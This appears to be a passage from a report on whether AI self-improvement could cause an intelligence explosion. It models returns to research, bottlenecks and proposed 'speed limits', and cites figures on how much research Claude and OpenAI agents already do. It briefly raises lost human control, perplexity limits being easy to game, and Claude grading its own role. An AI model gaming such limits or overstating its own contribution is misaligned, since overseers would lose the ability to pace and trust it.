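| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement in software before progress is ten times faster | Time taken |
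|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% as long | About 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 82% as long | About 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 91% as long | About 15 million-fold | 44 months |

Forethought's guess about the initial speed-up suggests that λ may be low. Davidson and Eth expect orders of magnitude more research labour on the day AI takes over all the research than people provide now, yet they guess that the doubling time would fall only from about six months to one or two. If a workforce 100 times larger speeds up progress by a factor of three to six, λ is between about 0.24 and 0.39. They may have allowed for the fixed supply of chips for experiments, a constraint that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds to the model.

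The workforce could be much larger than that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion would be enough for about 20 million researcher-days. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

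Twenty million copies of one model, however, would be less varied than 20 million people. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to make research more uniform because everybody uses the same or similar models. He thinks this worsens an older problem, in which individual researchers produce more and more while science as a whole advances more slowly. More uniform research means more duplicated work, which lowers λ and, if β stays the same, r as well.

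### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns outside AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). In every industry it examined, research effort had risen while progress per researcher had fallen. Thorstad cites its estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early draft, reported that research productivity in the semiconductor industry was falling by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

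These figures, often cited against an intelligence explosion, show only that β is above zero. To find r, we have to compare the extra effort with the progress it produced. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r was around 5. Davidson and Eth give similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but think these may be somewhat too high. Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, including equipment, and an r for labour alone would be lower.

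Chips didn't explode despite a high r because better chips did not automatically create more chip researchers. Companies had to hire them.

For the economy as a whole, r appears to be much lower. Chan and colleagues report that the number of American researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, or nearly 7% a year. Income per person grew by about 2% a year over the long run, which suggests an r of roughly 0.3. Ideas get harder to find both in chip design and in research generally, but full automation would make progress accelerate if AI research resembles chip design, while progress would slow if it resembles research in general.

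### Is today's loop strong enough?

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. While people still do part of it, research effort rises more slowly than software improves. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by φ (phi) per cent. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λφ−β), and progress accelerates only if

r × φ > 1

With full automation φ is 1, and the condition is r > 1, as before.

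Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate this product from public data. They take r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing power. They measure capability with the ECI, where one extra point requires roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if that point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

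Cunningham and colleagues then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for programmers, but Anthropic's engineers later reported being four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes φ about 0.6. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

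The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of threefold growth in efficiency. With Ho's more recent estimate of tenfold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would push r back down. For instance, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

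*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test, a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Like the k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, it has a threshold at 1. In the paper's model, AI could cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and could improve rapidly without ever crossing it.

### Naam's case against an explosion

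Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to reach a more sceptical conclusion. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI numbers, that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

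Naam's point about resources is true but doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes, which depend on r. In the model, steady percentage growth requires exponentially growing research effort whatever the value of r. If software doubles every year, effort has to grow fourfold a year when r is 0.5, but only by about 41% a year when r is 2.

Another objection is that his choice of axes determines his result. Suppose efficiency doubles every time research effort grows tenfold. A graph of efficiency against effort gets steadily flatter, which looks like diminishing returns. If the effort axis is made logarithmic, the same curve bends upwards and looks like an explosion. If both axes are logarithmic, it becomes a straight line with a slope of 0.3. Only that slope bears on r, and in this example it implies that progress would fizzle out.

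This objection works against any argument based on the shape of a curve, but not against Naam's figure of five to ten. Cunningham and colleagues note that rescaling capability doesn't change the strength of the loop. If each index point is half as large, it brings half as much extra research, but a given gain in efficiency yields twice as many points, so the two effects cancel.

The estimate of AI's help to researchers matters more. If that estimate is five to ten times too high in Cunningham and colleagues' model, those 16 ECI points raised total research effort by only about 30% to 60%, not fourfold. An error that large is plausible, since writing code is only part of research and engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

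But if r is 1, the same shortfall means that φ is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and full automation would raise it to 1. Automating the rest of the research would therefore be enough to make up the shortfall, unless something else became scarce. Naam argues well that an explosion hasn't begun, but his case that full automation wouldn't start one is much weaker.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities that a job requires, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

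### Older objections

Some sceptics think r is well below 1 because hard problems in general tend to bring diminishing returns. In chess, extra computing power brings steadily smaller rewards, and according to a post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, it is very plausible that designing machines is similar. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows barely faster than a straight line. The model gives exactly a straight line when λ is 1 and r is 0.5. Chess is also the only field in Forethought's list with a central estimate below 1. But the argument from chess is an analogy, and the fields closer to machine learning have higher estimates.

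François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and environments, and that most human ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. No person has ever designed anything smarter than themselves, so he saw no reason to expect one clever machine to do so. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet exponentially growing effort has brought only linear progress.

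His point about civilisation works well against Good, who imagined a single ultraintelligent machine. It is weaker against the model above, in which R can stand for millions of copies that read each other's results and use the same tools as people. His claim about science amounts to saying that r is close to zero, but that depends on how one measures progress. A quantity that doubles every decade grows exponentially in its own units but linearly if one counts the doublings. For chips, which have an agreed unit, similar data gave an r of about 5.

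Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* also argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. The chess example again depends on the units. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale measures how much more research a better AI would do.

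Thorstad's more serious challenge is about how long the growth has to last. Even if r is above 1 today, progress won't accelerate for long if r drops below 1 after two more doublings. It must drop eventually, because no algorithm can improve forever on the same chips. For progress to become ten times faster, r has to stay near 1.39 while software improves about 370-fold if we use Chan and colleagues' λ, or 3,900-fold if λ is 1.

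Davidson and Eth think software has plenty of room to improve, partly because people learn with much less computation than AI does. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data used about 800 times as much. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow the 370-fold improvement but not the 3,900-fold one. Software might surpass the brain's efficiency, or it might fall well short, since some of the brain's training happened in advance through evolution. Thorstad is right that nobody has strong evidence that r would stay high for so long.

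### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought it could not, because tools have helped people make better tools for centuries, and the gains have spread through trade and imitation. Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own thinking would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements, which earlier tools had not done.

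One of their examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that his team's tools would help it build still better ones. The published debate includes a chapter by Yudkowsky called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". In the model's terms, φ was tiny, because a better text editor speeds up only a small part of an inventor's work. AI that does all the research would be different, and that difference favours Yudkowsky.

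The model doesn't support Yudkowsky's further claim that a single project would pull ahead, since S could equally describe software that many companies share. An explosion could happen much as he expected, and its benefits could still spread in the way Hanson expected.

### Fast growth without an explosion

The least realistic part of the model is the curve that reaches infinity by a certain date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that such growth is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because each round of AI improving AI takes time, and that time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

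Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. Suppose each round takes a month, and software improves twofold in the first round, threefold in the second, fourfold in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about six billion times better, but it would never become infinite.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In Davidson and Eth's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in those ten months. They roughly compare this to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems now, including gains from extra hardware. With r = 3, five doublings would take less than two and a half months.

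Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on whether one happens. He has a point about the rate claim, because even the fizzling case is far faster than the 2% to 4% a year of collective human progress. The acceleration claim still depends on r × φ and on whether the loop would run short of anything besides ideas.

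## What could hold back AI that improves itself?

Even if good ideas stay easy to find, AI research could stall for lack of another input, such as computing power for experiments or people to check the results. Plenty of one input doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such a shortage a bottleneck. Bottlenecks lower φ, the extra research effort that better software provides, while diminishing returns lower r, the progress that extra effort produces. Progress can accelerate only if r × φ is above 1, so either bottlenecks or diminishing returns can prevent it.

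### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a thousand copies of a model can speed up a single job, also applies when AI speeds up only part of a project. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, that part takes f/s of the project's original time, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project can't go more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, however large s is. If 90% of the work becomes instant, a ten-month project still takes one month, a tenfold speedup. Making that 90% ten times faster already speeds up the project 5.3-fold, and making it a hundred times faster speeds it up 9.2-fold.

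If 90% of a project no longer takes any time, the remaining 10% takes up all the time. Halving the time spent on that part then doubles the project's speed, whereas at the start it would have shortened the project by only 5%.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article says the constraint became human review, in which engineers check each other's changes before merging them into the company's software. Suppose engineers had spent 80% of their time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If writing became instant, they could produce five times as much. To reach eight times, they would have to review faster, check less carefully or hand some of the reviewing to a machine.

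Anthropic did the last of these, and Claude now reviews every change. The company calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so a third is better than it sounds. But the figure doesn't show how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch, which matters more for whether it can replace human reviewers.

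Amdahl's law treats the share of tasks that only people can do as fixed, but better AI can reduce it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separately models two effects of better technology, which gets more AI research out of each chip and also shrinks the human share of tasks. Only the second effect raises the limit on the speed-up under Amdahl's law. If the human share falls from 10% to 1%, that limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

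### Combining researchers and chips

The need for computing power is harder to automate away. AI can write the code for an experiment in seconds, but the experiment still has to run on chips. If research labour becomes abundant and chips don't, the pace of progress will depend on how well labour can replace chips.

In a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use for this, more of either input always helps:

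R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

R is research effort, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or automated. The exponent γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. If γ is 0.5, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort, and ten thousand times the labour gives a hundred times.

A more general formula allows the inputs to be better or worse substitutes:

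R = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps the output. With γ at 0.5 and computing power fixed, extra labour has these effects:

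| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | None |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | 100 times | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 32 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is Amdahl's law again, with experiments as the part that doesn't get faster. At σ = 0.9 there is still a limit, but research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

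Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which progress would explode if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ equals 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), it requires r × (1−γ) to be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

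The Cobb–Douglas condition is harder to meet than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If 1−γ is a third, r has to be above 3, more than twice the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use. Development costs are only a rough guide to research costs, but they clearly suggest that r would have to be higher than 1.39.

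A low σ wouldn't stop progress. Once labour was abundant, research effort would grow about as fast as computing power for experiments, and the leading companies' total computing power has recently grown several-fold a year. Anthropic expects something like this in its scenario for AI that can fully improve itself, where available computing power would set the pace almost entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. The rate claim would hold comfortably in that scenario, but the acceleration claim would hold only if chip supply accelerated too.

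### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They used 27 observations of wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, was 2.58. This means that each time the price of labour relative to computing power doubled, companies used about six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power look like good substitutes on this estimate, so an intelligence explosion remains possible.

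The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. It gave an estimate of σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so computing power became cheaper per calculation but more expensive per full-scale experiment. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. That suggests they bought more of it in place of labour if its price is measured per calculation, but that they couldn't do without it if its price is measured per experiment.

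Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although it is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that same year, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could invalidate both if the true ratio changed.

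The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later described these findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, though using AI labour would reduce the cost.

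### Smaller and better experiments

Automated researchers might get around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and find that a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit on progress once but doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep raising the limit, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting large results from small tests. Gundlach's work on scale gives a reason for doubt, since the most valuable changes to language models saved far more computing power at large scale than at small scale.

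Researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement, a researcher who ran only those experiments would get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. Better choices could not speed up progress by more than that unless the improvements also got bigger. This report discusses how good AI's research judgement already is with the evidence from inside the companies.

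The compute needed for full-scale experiments may also have stopped growing so fast. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often much less. Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from 2025. If training runs stay the same size while a company's stock of chips quadruples, the company can run four times as many experiments near full scale. That would weaken the case for a low ceiling, though one company's figures for one year don't establish a trend.

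### Waiting for results

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. A hundred thousand high-end chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, need about a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If every round of self-improvement required training a new model from scratch at that scale, there could be only about 12 rounds a year.

Companies can shorten training if they accept a somewhat worse model. Cutting the training compute by 90% would reduce a month of training to three days and raise the model's reducible error by about 16%, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.063. Better algorithms could make up for that. Companies can also train an existing model further instead of starting again, so training time probably slows the loop without stopping it.

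Experiments outside a computer take longer than those run on one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can shorten the decades needed to learn a drug's long-term effects, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. These delays limit AI's effects on the world more than they limit AI research, most of which happens on computers. But economic delays can still slow AI's self-improvement. Better AI can earn money to buy more chips, but AI companies need time to find customers, and chip makers need years to build factories.

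### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models will do much of the work of building their successors, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress. Such progress requires that AI can improve itself without outside help, that each improvement makes the next one bigger, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks that adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

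Lambert's first example is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single metric, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. The best researchers also get many ideas to work together without one undermining another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

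Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem as a "growth spurt". Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by just under half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process. They also consider a case that Lambert's argument doesn't rule out, in which the loop keeps accelerating on narrow skills such as optimising code while other abilities improve slowly.

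Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is another argument from diminishing returns, and the evidence for it is weak. Allen pointed out that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900, but a count of patents doesn't measure their value, and American incomes have kept growing steadily since then. Lambert's point about narrow research is stronger. Rapid gains on automatically graded tasks can't refute it, because he expects AI to do well on those tasks.

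### Slowing down on purpose

People could also slow self-improving AI deliberately. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They noted that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up.

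The proposals became more specific in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity, a version of the error in scaling laws. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Companies would stop at an agreed level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step.

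On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed "speed limits" on self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait may get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

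The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines self-improvement continuing through six more generations of Claude, which would add only 12 weeks of waiting. He is right that the wait hardly slows anything today, but a fixed delay matters more as self-improvement speeds up. If each generation is twice as efficient as the last, and only the newest model can build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 doublings a year, or a 67-million-fold improvement. A 90-day wait allows at most four, or a 16-fold improvement. In practice the limit would be looser, because the company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

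A perplexity limit could stop progress altogether, but it would cover only part of training. Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which happens after the measurement. The last problem is serious because capability growth sped up around the time companies began using much more reinforcement learning.

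Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic itself has pointed out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and want to act on AI, but the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Local opposition already has some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

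### Months or years

A company that fully automated its research could have a hundred times as much research labour within weeks, but perhaps only four times as many chips a year later. Experiments, which need chips, could therefore become the main bottleneck within months, and more chips would take years to arrive.

| Bottleneck | When it would bind | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and decisions | Already does in places | AI that people trust to check AI, perhaps within months |
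| Computing power for experiments | Within months of full automation | Smaller or better-chosen experiments; more chips over several years |
| Training time | Weeks to months in each round | Shorter runs and further training of existing models |
| Voluntary waiting periods | 14 days per frontier model at Anthropic | The company could drop them at any time |
| Legal limits | 2027 at the earliest | Weak enforcement, or development in other countries |
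| Growing complexity | Gradually, over years | AI that can combine many improvements at once |
| Chip factories, power and financing | Over years | Higher revenue from AI and more construction |
| Trials and experience in the real world | Years to decades | Better simulations, for some questions |

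## How much AI research do machines already do?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and runs many of their experiments, but people still choose nearly all the problems. Most of the evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves in 2026. The evidence is much better for tasks with a clear goal than for judging what to work on.

### Writing the code

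By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Before February 2025, the share was a few per cent. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

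Even a share of 90% would not mean that engineers get ten times as much done. One guess, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was that their productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Some of the additional code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of work.

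The quality of the code has improved too. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as successful only if the user hadn't needed to correct anything.

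OpenAI's agents are less consistent. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Running experiments

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

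Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between Claude and a person is still informative because both work on the same task. Like chess and Go, the task has a number to improve and a quick, automatic test, features that helped machines at those games.

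Another project gave Claude more freedom. The problem was to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker one that makes mistakes. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak teacher, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

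The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. This result fits Lambert's objection about narrow research well, since the agents excelled at raising one score but their solution helped less elsewhere.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

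In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much of a company's research AI does overall, which a few impressive projects can't show. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. In between, AI first assists, then collaborates, and at AL4 leads, completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

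*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic calculated the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

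By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a task counts as "led" by AI only when AI does most of it. A task would move into that category if Claude's contribution grew from 45% to 55%. Claude also graded its own role, which could have biased the results. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor figures like these.

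### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

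A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without help. The table also shows the time horizons these success rates imply, using METR's curve and assuming the tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
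|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are rough because they rely on the curve holding for tasks much shorter than those in the data. The researchers also changed what they delegated during those months. If they learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would have risen even with the same models.

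Researchers complained to OpenAI's interviewers that the agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

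### Can AI judge what is worth trying?

Research judgement includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and recognising when an approach has failed. Agents do little of the problem-choosing at OpenAI, where high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text they produced in August. Tests of whether they could do more have given conflicting results.

Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

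The researcher had chosen poorly at these 129 moments, which made it easier for the models to do better. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better at only about 20% of them. If those two rates apply generally, people would have to choose poorly at more than two-thirds of decisions for Mythos Preview's suggestion to be better half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments.

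In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly about their scores. They estimate that another human researcher would pick the proposal these researchers preferred 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by several points, so it is uncertain whether the model is better than guessing.

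A third test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), had the opposite result. It gave models and people eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants designed experiments, the same coding agent ran them for everyone and reported the results, and participants then decided what to try next. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem. To reach the same score, the best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of Claude's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

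If that advantage carried over to full-scale research, computing power would limit research less, because each chip would yield more than twice as many useful results. It is less clear how fast the skill is improving. The models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but progress measured by final scores still doubles about every 14.6 months.

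The tests disagree partly because they set different tasks. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and the model learns from each result. In TASTE, the model has to predict which of two projects is worth doing before anyone has tried either, and its score depends on agreeing with experts who could be wrong. AI seems to be good at making progress on a problem by experiment but much worse at choosing which problem to work on.

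Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because major new ideas in AI come years apart and progress in between consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the doublings in efficiency that they could explain. If that pattern continues, automating everything except the rare big idea would leave out a major source of progress.

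### Busy agents and real progress

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting every eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Fortune (2026) reported this as more than three days of "research output" per day of human work, but running time doesn't measure output. An agent that spends eight hours on an idea that fails adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method.

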